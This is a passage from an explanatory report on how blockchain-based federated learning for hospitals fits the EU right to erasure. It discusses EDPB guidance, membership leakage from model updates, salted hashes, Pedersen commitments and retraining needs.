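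### Permanent records and the right to erasure

EU law gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased, but blockchains are designed to make erasure hard. This is a problem for hospitals, whose data describes patients. MELLODDY could largely ignore it because its data described molecules.

In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* for consultation. The board advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data-protection principles, and it doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. If a blockchain wasn't designed to allow the erasure of personal data, its operator might have to delete the whole chain. The board also recommends permissioned ledgers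 unless there are good reasons to choose another kind.

The guidelines raise the question of whether a model update counts as personal data. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues claim that Swarm Learning "completely fulfils local confidentiality regulations by design", because patients' records stay in the hospital. But the hospital still sends out parameters, and MELLODDY's tests showed that an update can reveal whether a given item was in the training data. If the same attack works on patients' records, the updates may be personal data too. BlockFL, which puts every update on the ledger, would then be very hard to reconcile with the guidelines. Biscotti would be easier to reconcile with them, although the models and totals it publishes can also leak information.

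Keeping only hashes on the ledger solves part of the problem, because a hash of something short is easy to reverse by guessing. If a hospital records the hash of a ten-digit patient number, a single graphics processor can try all ten billion possibilities within seconds. Adding a long secret random number before hashing prevents this, and once the hospital deletes both the random number and the record, the hash is useless.

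The Pedersen commitment offers a stronger guarantee. Every possible message has some random number that would produce the same commitment, so once the hospital deletes its message and random number, the commitment reveals nothing about the message, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Biscotti's commitments contain no random number, so anyone who can guess an update can check the guess against the ledger at any later time.

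Deleting stored updates also destroys evidence in designs like AuditFL, where auditors need them to replay a round. It doesn't remove a patient's influence from the model either. That may require retraining from the round in which the hospital first used the patient's record. A list of which datasets went into which models, like the one Substra's ledger kept, would help a hospital find the affected models, and an ordinary database can hold the same list.
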